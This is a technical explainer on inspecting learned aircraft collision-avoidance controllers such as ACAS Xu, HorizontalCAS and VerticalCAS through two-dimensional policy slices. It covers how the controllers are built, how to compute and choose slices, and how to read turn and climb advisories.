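# Inspecting Learned Aircraft Collision-Avoidance Controllers with Two-Dimensional Policy Slices

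## Learned collision-avoidance controllers and the pictures made of them

An airborne collision-avoidance system tracks the aircraft around it and recommends a manoeuvre when a collision looks likely. For decades engineers wrote the rules for these systems by hand. More recently, researchers have had computers derive the rules by optimising against a statistical model of how aircraft fly. The result is either a table with hundreds of millions of numbers or a neural network (a function with many adjustable weights, set by training). Nobody can read through a whole table or network of this kind, but a policy slice shows a small part of it as a picture.

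*Policy Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, by Julian, Lopez and colleagues, shows such a slice for a head-on encounter. The ownship, the aircraft that carries the controller, sits at the origin. The intruder, the other aircraft, flies in the opposite direction, and the slice covers intruder positions up to about 30,000 ft ahead of the ownship and 10,000 ft to either side. The colour of each point shows the advisory the controller would issue if the intruder were there. The five possible advisories are a weak or strong turn to either side and "clear of conflict" (COC), which means the ownship need not manoeuvre. Both headings, both speeds, the vertical situation and the previous advisory stay the same across the slice. The alert region consists of all the points where the advisory is not COC.

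Neighbouring points on the plot represent separate encounters, each at one instant, so the plot is not a map of a flight.

### What goes into the controller and what comes out

A controller that issues turns takes seven inputs, which together make up the state. The table lists them with their values in HorizontalCAS, an open-source system. Julian and Kochenderfer (2019) modelled HorizontalCAS on an early version of ACAS Xu, the collision-avoidance logic for unmanned aircraft, in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*.

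| Input | Symbol | Meaning | Values in HorizontalCAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range | $\rho$ | distance from ownship to intruder | 32 values, 0 to 50,000 ft |
| Bearing | $\theta$ | direction to the intruder, from the ownship's heading | 41 values, −180° to 180° |
| Relative heading | $\psi$ | intruder's heading relative to the ownship's | 41 values, −180° to 180° |
| Ownship speed | $v_{\text{own}}$ | | 200 ft/s only |
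| Intruder speed | $v_{\text{int}}$ | | 185 ft/s only |
| Tau | $\tau$ | time until vertical separation is lost | 81 values, 0 to 80 s |
| Previous advisory | $s_{\text{adv}}$ | the advisory last issued | 5 values |

Tau is the least obvious of these variables. A turning controller can't change altitude, so its designers reduce the vertical geometry to a single number, $\tau$, the seconds left until the aircraft lose vertical separation. At $\tau = 0$ they have already lost it, and only horizontal distance can keep them apart. Using one number keeps the state small, which matters because the optimisation has to visit every combination of values, as Katz, Moss and colleagues (2025) explain in *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*. The state includes the previous advisory so that the optimisation can penalise changes of advisory.

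With a bar over each input that stays constant, the colour of a slice at the point $(x, y)$ is

$$c(x,y) = \pi(\rho, \theta, \bar\psi, \bar v_{\text{own}}, \bar v_{\text{int}}, \bar\tau, \bar s_{\text{adv}}), \qquad \rho = \sqrt{x^2+y^2}, \quad \theta = \operatorname{atan2}(y, x)$$

where $\pi$, the policy, is the rule that assigns an advisory to every state. There are five bars, and without all five values the picture is close to meaningless. For one HorizontalCAS slice Julian and Kochenderfer give a relative heading of −90°, a tau of zero and a previous advisory of COC; the two speeds never change in that system.

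The advisories are less precise than the colours suggest. The ACAS Xu table uses a single rate for each type of turn, 1.5 degrees per second for weak and 3.0 for strong. HorizontalCAS uses ranges. Weak left means a left turn of 1 to 2 degrees per second, strong left means 2 to 4, and COC allows turns of up to 1.5 degrees per second in either direction. A left turn of 1 to 1.5 degrees per second therefore complies with both weak left and COC.

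Controllers that issue climbs and descents follow the same pattern. Their inputs are the intruder's relative altitude, the vertical rates of the two aircraft, the previous advisory and tau, which here is the time until loss of *horizontal* separation. Julian and Kochenderfer's VerticalCAS has nine advisories: COC, do not climb, do not descend, climb or descend at 1500 ft/min or more, and strengthened climbs and descents at 1500 or 2500 ft/min or more. Katz and colleagues' vertical slices plot relative altitude on the vertical axis against time to collision, so they look more like a side view than a map.

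### Where the advisories come from

Designing these controllers usually starts with a Markov decision process, a model for making a sequence of choices under uncertainty. It consists of the states $s$, the actions $a$ (here the advisories), a reward $R(s,a)$, and the probability $T(s' \mid s,a)$ that advisory $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$ at the next step. In VerticalCAS, a step is one second. Each of the two aircraft accelerates at one of three rates, the middle one with probability 0.5 and the two extremes with probability 0.25 each, so each pair of state and advisory has nine possible next states.

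The designers express their goals through the reward, which includes a large penalty for a near mid-air collision (NMAC). VerticalCAS defines an NMAC as less than 100 ft of vertical and less than 500 ft of horizontal separation. Smaller penalties apply to issuing any alert, reversing an advisory's direction, and strengthening or weakening an advisory. HorizontalCAS adds a small penalty for returning to COC after a turn while the aircraft are still on a collision course. Without the smaller penalties, the best policy would alert at the slightest risk, and pilots would soon stop trusting it.

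Designers set the size of each penalty by tuning. *Optimized and Trusted Collision Avoidance for Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* (Sunberg, Kochenderfer and Pavone, 2016) uses a simpler model of two drones that penalizes a deviation from course by $c_{\text{dev}}$ and an NMAC by $\lambda$, and proposes sweeping through values of $\lambda$ until the collision risk reaches the desired level. An alert region in a slice therefore depends on these penalties as well as the geometry of the encounter. Two controllers can have alert regions of different sizes because one was designed with a smaller penalty for alerts, even if neither contains an error.

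Given the model, dynamic programming computes a score $Q(s,a)$ for every advisory in every state. It works backwards from the moment of possible collision. For a state just before that moment, the algorithm takes each advisory in turn, averages the values of the possible next states by their probability and adds the immediate reward. The best of the resulting scores becomes the value of the state, and the algorithm moves one step further back. Julian and Kochenderfer write the update as

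$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\, \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

where $\gamma$ is a discount factor that makes the calculation converge. The stored scores form the score table, and the policy is to issue the best-scoring advisory:

$$\pi(s) = \arg\max_{a} Q(s,a)$$

Some implementations store costs and take the minimum, and some papers use both conventions. Katz and colleagues first describe the ACAS X table as one of costs, from which the logic picks the lowest, and later as one of values, from which it picks the highest. Julian and colleagues, in the compression study with the head-on slice, give the rule with a maximum but elsewhere describe the best action as the one with the lowest score. Anyone who plots a table or network from another group's files should check the sign convention first, because using the wrong one plots the worst advisory at every point.

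Because sensors are imperfect, ACAS X works in flight with a set of possible states $s^{(i)}$, each with a weight $b(s^{(i)})$, and chooses the advisory with the highest weighted score, $\arg\max_a \sum_i b(s^{(i)})\,Q(s^{(i)},a)$. It also adds penalties during flight, for instance to suppress descents close to the ground. An ordinary slice leaves out both steps and shows the advisory for an exactly known state, so near the edge of an alert region the equipment on board could well issue a different one.

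### Tables, imitations and networks trained from reward

A score table can serve as the controller directly. It is "learned" only loosely, because each entry is calculated from a model without training examples, though no engineer wrote the entries either. Engineers can also train a neural network to reproduce the table's scores and carry only the network on board. A third option is to train a network by reinforcement learning, without a table. The network issues advisories in simulated encounters, and the training procedure adjusts its weights to favour those that earned more reward.

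A slice of an imitation network can be compared with the slice of its table at the same fixed inputs, and any mismatch shows up as a patch of the wrong colour. A network trained by reinforcement learning has no table to compare against, so an odd patch in its slice may be a mistake or a good manoeuvre that nobody had thought of. Julian, Lopez and colleagues proposed reinforcement learning as future work, mainly because building a table and then fitting a network to it makes every change of reward function slow to try out. Katz and colleagues count reinforcement learning among existing research, and add that such techniques are often brittle and need careful tuning.

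Controllers were trained to imitate the score table because the table took too much memory. Dynamic programming for the horizontal logic of ACAS Xu produced hundreds of gigabytes of scores. Removing some of the states where scores vary smoothly cut that by a factor of 180, to 120 million states with five advisories each. Those 600 million numbers took more than 2 GB, which was still too much for certified avionics. Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018), in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, put the practical limit for existing hardware at around 120 MB, though there is no formal one, and certifying new hardware is slow and expensive. Ordinary file compression did not help because the computer would have to unpack the table into memory before using it. A linear formula fitted to the scores did no better than guessing the average everywhere, because its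 typical error was about as large as the spread of the scores.

A network of about 600,000 weights takes up 2.4 MB, roughly a thousandth of the table's size, and its advisories mostly agree with the table's. In many states the two best advisories have nearly equal scores, so a tiny error can swap them and change the colour of that state in a slice. The researchers therefore trained the network with a heavier penalty for errors that underrated the table's best advisory or overrated any other.

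The network takes less memory than the table but is harder to inspect. A person checking one state of the ACAS Xu table per second would need almost four years, but every entry can be checked, and between entries the lookup returns the nearest one. The network instead gives scores at every point of a continuous space, and no single weight corresponds to a particular encounter. Julian and Kochenderfer call the outputs of such functions difficult to predict and point out that simulation tries only a finite number of encounters. Sunberg and colleagues observed that regulators tend, "sometimes rightly", to distrust any directly optimised logic, neural or not, because of its perceived complexity.

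As a quick check, researchers in the compression studies plotted the same policy slice for the original table and each compressed version, then looked for differences in the alert regions. Katz and colleagues use slices to explain the optimised logic to newcomers. Both uses depend on choosing a few slices well, because there are too many to inspect them all. Even with its speeds fixed, HorizontalCAS has 41 relative headings, 81 values of tau and 5 previous advisories, which gives 16,605 different slices over range and bearing.

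### Which of these systems fly in 2026

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has funded the development of ACAS X since 2009. This family of systems is meant to succeed the hand-written rules of TCAS II, which large airliners carry today. According to EUROCONTROL's *ACAS Guide* (2025), its logic is a numeric lookup table. The guide lists published standards for ACAS Xa (large manned aircraft) and its extension Xo (special operations such as closely spaced parallel approaches), Xu (unmanned aircraft) and sXu (small unmanned aircraft). A helicopter version, Xr, is still in preparation. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-354* (2026) opened a draft standard for comment in March, and in June the FAA (2026) still listed the American counterpart to that standard as in progress.

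ACAS Xa is the furthest along. Under the EU regulation on EUR-Lex (2025), large turbine-powered aeroplanes must carry either TCAS II version 7.1 or ACAS Xa from March 2025. It is less clear whether airlines fly with it. In *ACAS X Is Already in the Cockpit*, an opinion piece of May 2026, Bianco writes that it has been operational on commercial aircraft for years. But in April 2025 EUROCONTROL could not say when the first equipped aircraft would operate in Europe or when manufacturers would have equipment to sell, and the FAA does not expect to finish its airworthiness guidance for the current Xa standard until April 2027. Xa is approved, but Bianco's article alone is weak evidence that airlines have used it for years.

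ACAS Xu, the source of most of the tables and networks behind published turning slices, is further from operational use. It flew in tests on NASA's Ikhana aircraft in 2014, and its standard dates from December 2020. In February 2026, the FAA (2026) signed the technical standard order covering Xu, under which manufacturers can get equipment approved. The FAA expects the accompanying advisory circular in June 2028. According to EUROCONTROL's April 2025 guide, Xu was not yet approved for European airspace.

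These standards do not make the neural versions operational. Bianco writes that onboard implementations compress the table with neural networks, but EUROCONTROL describes a lookup table. Katz and colleagues, writing in October 2025, describe neural compression as an idea explored in recent work. The networks in the literature are research prototypes trained on early ACAS Xu tables, or notional systems such as VerticalCAS and HorizontalCAS, which Julian and Kochenderfer built partly because some of the real logic was not public. A flaw in a slice of one of these networks is therefore not evidence of a fault in equipment that flies.

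## How to choose and compute a policy slice

A slice can only answer a narrow question, so it helps to have one before plotting anything. "Is this controller any good?" is too broad. "Which way does the controller turn the ownship when a slightly faster aircraft converges from the left at the same altitude?" works, because it already settles the relative heading, both speeds and a tau of zero. From there the procedure is mostly routine:

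1. State the question.
2. Pick the two inputs to vary.
3. Fix every other input and record each value with its unit.
4. If the controller has a separate network for each previous advisory and tau, load the right one.
5. Lay a grid of points over the part of the plane that matters.
6. Convert each point into the inputs the network expects, such as range and bearing.
7. Normalise those inputs, which means shifting and scaling them as in training.
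8. Evaluate the network, or look up the table, to get one score per advisory.
9. Strike out any advisory that may not follow the previous one, and take the best score among the rest.
10. Colour the point by the winning advisory.

Removing the forbidden advisories in step 9 is easy to forget, but without it a vertical slice can show advisories that the system would never issue. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, choose only among permitted advisories, so that a climb, for example, never directly follows a strong descent.

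A slice takes little time to compute. A window of 30,000 by 20,000 ft with a point every 100 ft in each direction has 60,501 points. Julian and colleagues timed their large ACAS Xu network at 77 microseconds per evaluation with an optimised mathematics library, so evaluating it at every point would take under five seconds.

### One point worked through

An intruder 10,000 ft ahead of the ownship and 5,000 ft to its left is at a range of $\sqrt{10{,}000^2 + 5{,}000^2} \approx 11{,}180$ ft. Its bearing is $\operatorname{atan2}(5{,}000,\,10{,}000) \approx 26.6°$, or 0.464 radians, with left counted as positive.

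The fixed inputs can come from MathWorks' MATLAB tutorial *Explore ACAS Xu Neural Networks*, which covers 45 published prototype networks. Its "Left Abeam" encounter fits the question above. The ownship flies at 954.6 ft/s, and the intruder flies at 1,050 ft/s on a heading 24.6° to the right of the ownship's. Tau is zero and the previous advisory is COC.

Those last two values select the network. COC is first in the list of five previous advisories and zero is first in the list of nine taus, so the right file is 1_1. When the two numbers differ, their order matters. The tutorial's stated naming pattern puts tau first, but in its own example the file 3_2 stands for a previous advisory of weak right (third in its list) and a tau of one second (second in its list). The previous advisory therefore comes first, as it does in NNV's *ACAS Xu Collision Avoidance*, a tutorial for a verification tool.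 Someone who followed the stated pattern would load 2_3 instead of 3_2 and get the network for a previous advisory of weak left and a tau of five seconds.

There are two versions of these files. One takes inputs in feet, radians and feet per second. The other, used in a yearly competition for verification tools, needs each input normalised by subtracting a mean and dividing by a range. For the worked point, the normalised distance is $(11{,}180 - 19{,}791)/60{,}261 = -0.143$. The table shows all five inputs for this point and for the point where the Left Abeam encounter starts.

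| Input | 10,000 ft ahead, 5,000 ft left | Normalised | 43,736 ft directly left | Normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Range | 11,180 ft | −0.143 | 43,736 ft | 0.397 |
| Bearing | 0.464 rad | 0.074 | 1.571 rad | 0.250 |
| Relative heading | −0.430 rad | −0.068 | −0.430 rad | −0.068 |
| Ownship speed | 954.6 ft/s | 0.277 | 954.6 ft/s | 0.277 |
| Intruder speed | 1,050 ft/s | 0.375 | 1,050 ft/s | 0.375 |

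Both points belong to the same slice, since only range and bearing differ. MathWorks reports that the network's advisory is COC for the point directly to the left. The tutorial then shortens only the range, and the advisory becomes weak right, then strong right, and finally strong left when the separation is close to zero. Since the previous advisory stays at COC throughout, these results give the colours along one line of the slice, from the far left to the ownship at the centre.

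MathWorks does not list the advisory for the point at 10,000 and 5,000 ft, and getting it means running the network with the first column of numbers. It is still possible to work out roughly what to expect. If both aircraft fly straight, Julian and colleagues give the time to their closest approach as

$$t = -\frac{x\,\dot x + y\,\dot y}{\dot x^2 + \dot y^2}, \qquad \dot x = v_{\text{int}}\cos\psi - v_{\text{own}}, \quad \dot y = v_{\text{int}}\sin\psi$$

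Here $\dot x$ is nearly zero and $\dot y$ is −437 ft/s. The intruder keeps pace with the ownship, drifts to the right and crosses 10,000 ft in front of it after 11 seconds, so COC is the most likely result. A strong turn would be surprising and would be a reason to check the plotting code first.

The Left Abeam line is a good test of that code for sign errors. If bearing has the wrong sign, the intruder starts on the right and flies away, and the alerts along the line should mostly disappear. Different axis conventions can also mirror a plot. Julian and Kochenderfer's formulas put "ahead" on $x$ and "left" on $y$, while the MathWorks code puts "right" on $x$ and "ahead" on $y$, so the worked point is (−5,000, 10,000) on the MathWorks axes.

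In the original files, the advisory with the lowest score is selected. MathWorks' conversion multiplies the last layer by −1, so the advisory with the highest score is selected instead. In the competition version, the outputs also need to be multiplied by 373.95 and then have 7.52 added. This rescaling is the same for all five outputs, so it does not change which advisory is selected, but a raw difference of 0.01 between two advisories' scores corresponds to a rescaled difference of about 3.7.

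Julian and Kochenderfer trained 40 networks for HorizontalCAS, one for each combination of previous advisory and tau (0, 5, 10, 15, 20, 30, 40 or 60 seconds), and they round any other tau down to the nearest of these values. A slice labelled 59 seconds therefore comes from the 40-second network and is identical to the slice for 40. For their safety proofs, they trained networks that take $x$ and $y$ directly, so converting to range and bearing would give those networks the wrong inputs.

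The caption should name the software version as well as the fixed inputs. Christensen and colleagues list the ranges in the released HorizontalCAS code, which differ from those in the 2019 paper. In the code, the intruder can be up to 56,000 ft away, compared with 50,000 ft in the paper, and both aircraft fly at 200 ft/s, whereas the paper sets the intruder's speed at 185 ft/s.

### Which plane, and which aircraft to move

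The natural inputs to vary are the two coordinates of the intruder's position for a controller that issues turns, and relative altitude and tau for one that issues climbs and descents. In a simple example, *Risk-Driven Design of Perception Systems* (2022) fixes the relative vertical rate at zero and the previous advisory at COC, then colours each point in the slice by whether the controller advises climb, descend or COC.

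The sign convention for relative altitude also varies. That study subtracts the intruder's altitude from the ownship's, so a positive value means the ownship is higher, while in VerticalCAS a positive value means the intruder is higher. The main climb region therefore belongs in the upper half of that study's plot and the lower half of a VerticalCAS plot. Units differ as well. The VerticalCAS paper gives vertical rates in feet per minute, while Christensen and colleagues list the same limits in feet per second. Entering 25 feet per second as 25, where the network expects 1,500 feet per minute, produces a believable slice for nearly level flight.

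A pixel in the altitude plane represents more encounters than one in the position plane because it covers every horizontal geometry with the same countdown, whether the intruder is approaching the ownship head-on or overtaking it.

The question a slice is meant to answer determines the values of the variables held fixed. In *Verifying Aircraft Collision Avoidance Neural Networks Through Linear Approximations of Safe Regions* (2019), the slices have a climbing ownship and a level intruder. If both aircraft were level, a slice over the same two variables would not show how the controller handles a climb into traffic.

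A slice can vary the ownship's position instead of the intruder's. Sunberg and colleagues fix the intruder in place, and each pixel shows the advisory for an ownship at that point, pointing north. The value of a state in their problem depends on the drone's distance to its destination, which would be constant across the plot if only the intruder moved. Most ACAS X-style controllers don't take a destination as input, so it is simpler to keep the ownship at the origin for them.

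### What to plot between the table's entries

A slice of the HorizontalCAS table contains at most 32 × 41 = 1,312 entries, however many pixels the plot has. The table's bearings are 9° apart, which is about 1,750 ft at the range of the worked point. That point would take its colour from the entry at 27°.

Nearest-neighbour lookup uses the closest entry, which gives the alert regions jagged, wedge-shaped edges. Interpolation instead averages the scores of the surrounding entries and then picks the best. This makes the edges smoother but blurs any real jumps in the scores.

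The plot should use the same interpolation rule as the controller does in flight, because the choice can affect safety. MathWorks' *Verify and Deploy Airborne Collision Avoidance System (ACAS) Xu Neural Networks* warns that the wrong interpolation scheme can result in collisions. Julian and colleagues found a simulated encounter in which the network alerted seven seconds before the table and avoided a near mid-air collision, which they attribute to the network's smoother interpolation. If the controller's rule is unknown, plotting the slice with each candidate rule shows how much the edges between advisories depend on that choice.

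The advisory itself must never be averaged. In pycasx, an open-source Python package for HorizontalCAS and VerticalCAS, weak left is 1, weak right is 2 and strong left is 3, so averaging the two left turns gives a weak right turn. Plotting software that smooths images by default can average advisories this way without warning, so smoothing should be off.

A grid of pixels can also miss features smaller than its spacing, even with a network.

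### The winner alone, or the margin too

An ordinary slice shows which advisory won and hides by how much. A margin plot shows the gap between the best score and the runner-up:

$$m(x,y) = Q_{(1)}(x,y) - Q_{(2)}(x,y)$$

where $Q_{(1)}$ and $Q_{(2)}$ are the highest and second-highest scores (with costs, the second-lowest minus the lowest). If no score is off by more than $e$, the winner can only change where the margin is below $2e$. The typical error of the large ACAS Xu network was 0.923, so table margins under about 2 deserve some suspicion.

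Margins also help explain odd shapes in a policy slice. Sunberg and colleagues' controller chooses a separation distance to keep from the intruder, and its policy slice has a thin band of the smallest distance running through the middle of a cautious region. The band appears because all the distances score equally there and the controller breaks ties by choosing the least cautious one. It could be mistaken for a dangerous gap, but a margin plot would show a margin of zero across the band.

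Margins from a network need more caution than margins from a table. The training penalty that protects the best advisory also pushes its score up and the others down, so the network's margins tend to be too wide. Julian and colleagues noticed this when the small penalties that ACAS Xu adds in flight changed the table's advisories but had little effect on the network's. The network's second-best advisory is also unreliable. In their comparison, the network's best advisory differed from the table's in 2.07% of states, but the best two or their order differed in 23.83%.

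Some networks have no meaningful margin. Christensen and colleagues mostly trained theirs to output 1 for the best advisory and 0 for the rest. For small networks, this worked much better than learning the scores, but the outputs no longer measure how much worse the second-best advisory would be.

Plotting a single score can also be useful. When Julian and colleagues plotted the COC score for an intruder crossing at a right angle, they saw a dark band extending from the ownship. Scores were −15 or lower inside the band and near zero far outside it. The band came from a penalty on COC that applies when the previous advisory was a turn and the aircraft would pass within 4,000 ft of each other if both flew straight. The network fitted this jump badly, so the researchers removed the penalty from the training data and added it back to the network's output. Anyone plotting a network trained this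 way has to add it back too. If the previous advisory in the worked slice were a turn, the penalty would cover a band 8,000 ft wide extending to the left, and the point 10,000 ft ahead would lie outside it.

### One panel or a grid of panels

A single slice can hide serious errors elsewhere in the policy. Julian and colleagues also compressed the ACAS Xu table by "folding" it, which means storing similar parts only once. In a head-on slice at a tau of zero, the most heavily folded version looked almost identical to the original. At a tau of 60 seconds, when the aircraft were far from losing vertical separation, the folded version still had its tau-zero alert region, but the original policy was different.

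The obvious remedy is a grid of small slices with the same window and colours. For HorizontalCAS, the grid has a row for each of the eight tau values and a column for each of the five previous advisories. This gives 40 panels, one per network, all at the same relative heading. Because each network was trained separately, a clean panel for one is little evidence about the networks in neighbouring panels.

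HyperSlice, a layout for functions of many variables, arranges slices through one chosen point in a square matrix, with one panel for each pair of inputs and single-variable plots along the diagonal. *Visualization of High-dimensional Scalar Functions Using Principal Parameterizations* (2018) adapts this layout for curved surfaces. HorizontalCAS has five varying inputs, which make ten pairs, and ACAS Xu has seven inputs and 21 pairs. The matrix suits a single suspicious encounter because it shows which inputs the advisory is sensitive to. It is less suited to general inspection, because few people can picture a plane of range against relative heading and all the panels show the neighbourhood of one point.

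The tool Sliceplorer overlays many one-dimensional slices. *FuNNscope* (2022), which applies the method to the training error of neural networks, notes that the method works beyond three dimensions but that each line depends on the values of all the other inputs. For a collision-avoidance controller, the lines could be the five scores plotted against range. The advisory changes wherever the top two lines cross, so this is a good way to examine a boundary that looks wrong in a two-dimensional slice.

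### How many slices there are, and which to look at

The HorizontalCAS table has 16,200 distinct slices over range and bearing. The 40-network version has only eight tau values, which leaves 40 × 8 × 5 = 1,600. Both counts use 40 headings because two of the 41 grid values, −180° and 180°, are the same heading. Counting all 41 gives 16,605 and 1,640.

A network can also be evaluated at headings between the table's values, so 41 is only a convention. Varying the speeds multiplies the number of slices. The ACAS Xu networks accept ownship speeds from 100 to 1,200 ft/s and intruder speeds from 0 to 1,200 ft/s. Even in steps of 100 ft/s, that makes 156 pairs of speeds, which with 40 headings and 45 networks gives 280,800 slices. VerticalCAS has 13,689 slices of altitude against tau. With several intruders, there are far more slices than in any of these cases.

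A computer could draw all 16,605 HorizontalCAS slices in about a day, even at the speed of the large ACAS Xu network. A person would need 46 hours to look at each one for ten seconds and would lose concentration long before finishing, so the main problem is choosing which slices to look at.

Using left-right symmetry first cuts the 1,600 slices to 808. Swapping left and right everywhere, including in the previous advisory and the output advisory, should leave a turning policy nearly unchanged. Julian and colleagues used this symmetry to fold the ACAS Xu table. A network may not be symmetric, though, so a few mirrored pairs are worth plotting, and any mismatch is worth reporting. An exact head-on encounter can produce a harmless mismatch, because left and right may tie and the software then returns whichever comes first in its list.

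A reasonable basic set of slices covers each of the 40 networks at headings of 0°, 45°, 90°, 135° and 180°, which makes five sheets of 40 panels. This set includes every network but misses behavior that appears only at headings in between, such as 63°.

The next slices should come from a search. *Interactive slice visualization for exploring machine learning models* (2021) describes "tours", algorithms that step through slices automatically and stop at those close to many real data points or those where the fitted models behave in interesting ways. For policy slices, the real data would be recorded or simulated encounters, which show the combinations of heading, speed and tau that aircraft actually meet. Interesting behaviour could mean many disagreements with the table or many small margins. Christensen and colleagues checked each HorizontalCAS network at all 53,792 of its table points,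 about 2.2 million points in total, so ranking every slice by its disagreements is feasible. The two criteria will select different slices because the most dangerous encounters are rare, so it would be a mistake to search only for slices close to many encounters.

A random sample of slices helps catch defects that either approach would miss. If 300 slices drawn at random show no visible defect, then with 95% confidence fewer than about 1% of all the slices have one. This bound does not measure how serious any remaining defects might be.

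If the selection rule isn't set before anyone looks at the plots, or the record doesn't include every slice plotted, the slices in a report may just be the tidiest ones. Interactive tools make it harder to stick to a rule and keep a full record. For example, sisl's *VerticalCAS* (2018), the system's code repository, includes a notebook for plotting its policies interactively. The notebook is excellent for finding odd behavior by chance, but unless someone writes down the settings, nobody can tell afterwards what was checked.

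### Combinations that make no sense

The software will colour any combination of inputs, including ones that cannot occur. The previous advisory is the most common cause of such combinations. A slice with "strong left" as the previous advisory assumes, at every pixel, that the controller issued a strong left one second ago, but the controller probably never would have done so for a slower intruder 40,000 ft behind the ownship.

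The slices themselves allow a rough check of whether a state with a previous advisory of strong left can arise in normal operation. At HorizontalCAS speeds, the intruder moves at most 385 ft relative to the ownship in one second, and the ownship's turn shifts the bearing by up to 4°. If no slice for the preceding second, at a similar heading, shows a strong left within that distance and angle, the state cannot arise. A precise answer requires computing reachable sets. Advisories in states that cannot arise have little bearing on safety, whether they look odd or sensible.

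However, slices through rare but possible states should stay in the set, even if those states look absurd. For example, an ownship can still be climbing after an advisory to descend if the pilot reacts late.

Speeds can be unrealistic too. Christensen and colleagues take their maximum ground speed, 600 knots (about 1,013 ft/s), from the published standards. The ACAS Xu networks accept speeds up to 1,200 ft/s, and even the Left Abeam intruder, at 1,050 ft/s, slightly exceeds that limit. An intruder speed of zero could describe a hovering helicopter but not an aeroplane.

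The network returns scores even outside the range of its training data, where it has learned nothing. If a square window reaches 50,000 ft in each direction, its corners are 70,700 ft from the origin, well beyond the HorizontalCAS limit. Some code silently replaces out-of-range values with the nearest permitted one, which fills the corners with colours from the edge of the permitted range. It is better to leave the corners grey. The pixel at the origin also needs a rule, because an intruder at zero range has no bearing.

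Angles need wrapping to the interval from −180° to 180°. The sample output in pycasx's *API Mode* contains relative headings of 181.26° and 317.04°, which should be −178.74° and −42.96° before they enter a network trained on that interval. The same samples have negative taus, ranges above 80,000 ft, and an advisory of −1, which is not one of the five advisories.

Even correctly wrapped angles have a discontinuity. The bearing is close to 180° just left of the ownship's tail and close to −180° just right of it, so neighbouring positions give the network values at opposite ends of an input's range. Christensen and colleagues suspect that such discontinuities are one reason why their HorizontalCAS networks made proportionally more errors than their VerticalCAS ones, and they suggest using the sine and cosine of each angle as inputs instead. In a position slice, the bearing discontinuity runs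 straight back from the ownship, so it won't appear in a plot that covers only the airspace ahead.

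## How to read turn and climb advisories with one intruder

The shapes in both turn and climb slices come mostly from one comparison. At every point, the optimisation weighs an alert now against issuing COC for one more second and reconsidering. Let $p_{\text{alert}}$ be the probability of an NMAC after alerting now, and $p_{\text{wait}}$ the probability after waiting a second and then acting as well as possible. If an NMAC costs $C$ and alerting now costs an extra $c$, the alert wins roughly when

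$$C\,(p_{\text{wait}} - p_{\text{alert}}) > c$$

This is only rough, because waiting also changes the penalties from later alerts. When the intruder is far away or leaving, both probabilities are near zero and the policy selects COC. When the intruder is too close for any manoeuvre to help, both are near one and the policy again selects COC. The alert region lies in between. *Risk-Driven Design of Perception Systems* offers some support for this. For each state, it calculated how much riskier missing the intruder is than detecting it, and the difference was largest where there was just enough time left to avoid a collision.

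The size of the region depends on $c$. When Julian and Kochenderfer lowered the alerting cost in HorizontalCAS, the alert regions grew. The retrained networks kept the aircraft further apart but alerted more often.

### Turns: an intruder crossing from the left

In Julian and Kochenderfer's example slice of HorizontalCAS, the relative heading is −90°, so the intruder flies towards the ownship's right. The previous advisory is COC and tau is zero. In the model, tau then stays at zero, so the controller has to keep the aircraft apart horizontally from then on.

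Subtracting the ownship's velocity from the intruder's shows where to expect the alert region. With $x$ ahead and $y$ to the left, the relative velocity is (−200, −185) ft/s. Seen from the ownship, the intruder moves backwards and to the right at 272 ft/s, so it can only hit the ownship if it starts on the line 43° left of straight ahead. The alert region should be a band around that line, starting near the ownship.

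If both aircraft flew straight, the positions leading to an NMAC would form a strip extending 500 ft on each side of the line. The model allows random turns of up to 1.5 degrees per second for an ownship under COC and 1 degree per second for the intruder, which blur the strip increasingly with distance. An intruder behind the ownship and to its right is already moving away, so most of that side of the plot should be COC.

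The boundary between left and right advisories lies near the same line. An intruder at a bearing smaller than 43° will cross in front of the ownship, and a left turn takes the ownship behind it. At a larger bearing, the intruder will pass behind the ownship, and a right turn keeps the ownship clear. A correct slice therefore has left turns for some intruders on the left, which is easy to mistake for an error.

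The boundary between left and right does not have to follow the line exactly. The table gives the latest moment each turn can start and still keep the aircraft 500 ft apart, for an intruder flying straight on an exact collision course. The figures follow from Julian and Kochenderfer's equations of motion and the average turn rate for each advisory.

| Turn | Rate | Time before collision | Range |
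|---|---|---|---|
| Weak left | 1.5°/s | 16.8 s | 4,600 ft |
| Weak right | 1.5°/s | 15.5 s | 4,200 ft |
| Strong left | 3°/s | 12.1 s | 3,300 ft |
| Strong right | 3°/s | 10.8 s | 2,900 ft |

Right turns can start slightly later because they turn the ownship towards the intruder's heading, which slows the approach. Right-turn colours might therefore extend slightly past the line. But a right turn also leaves the two aircraft flying almost parallel, possibly for a long time, and the optimisation also accounts for that, so only the score table gives the exact boundary.

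The table also shows why strong advisories lie inside weak ones. A weak right turn is enough at 4,200 ft or more, but only a strong one works between 2,900 and 4,200 ft. The random turns should make the controller alert earlier than these figures suggest, but the order stays the same. The right turns in the Left Abeam encounter also came in this order.

Weaker manoeuvres need even more room. *Collision Risk and Operational Impact of Speed Change Advisories* (Katz, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2022) tested a controller that only speeds up or slows down, at a sixteenth of the acceleration of gravity. It tended to alert at longer range than the turning and climbing controllers. The paper's plots of alerting range resemble policy slices but come from simulated flights with sensor noise and an ownship that does not respond to any alert.

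### What changes the turn picture

Relative heading rotates the band and changes how fast the intruder moves along it. The bearing of the collision line is

$$\theta_c = \operatorname{atan2}(-v_{\text{int}}\sin\psi,\; v_{\text{own}} - v_{\text{int}}\cos\psi)$$

At the speeds in the 2019 paper, this gives the following values.

| Relative heading | Collision bearing | Closing speed | Distance closed in 20 s |
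|---|---|---|---|
| 0° (same direction) | 0° | 15 ft/s | 300 ft |
| −45° | 62° | 148 ft/s | 2,960 ft |
| −90° | 43° | 272 ft/s | 5,450 ft |
| −135° | 22° | 356 ft/s | 7,110 ft |
| 180° (head-on) | 0° | 385 ft/s | 7,700 ft |

Positive headings give the same bands on the right. A head-on slice should have a long band directly ahead of the ownship, with left and right advisories meeting along its center. At a relative heading of zero, the ownship overtakes so slowly that random turns matter more than closing speed, and the advisory region should be compact. In the released code, both aircraft fly at 200 ft/s, so that heading has no closing speed and no collision line.

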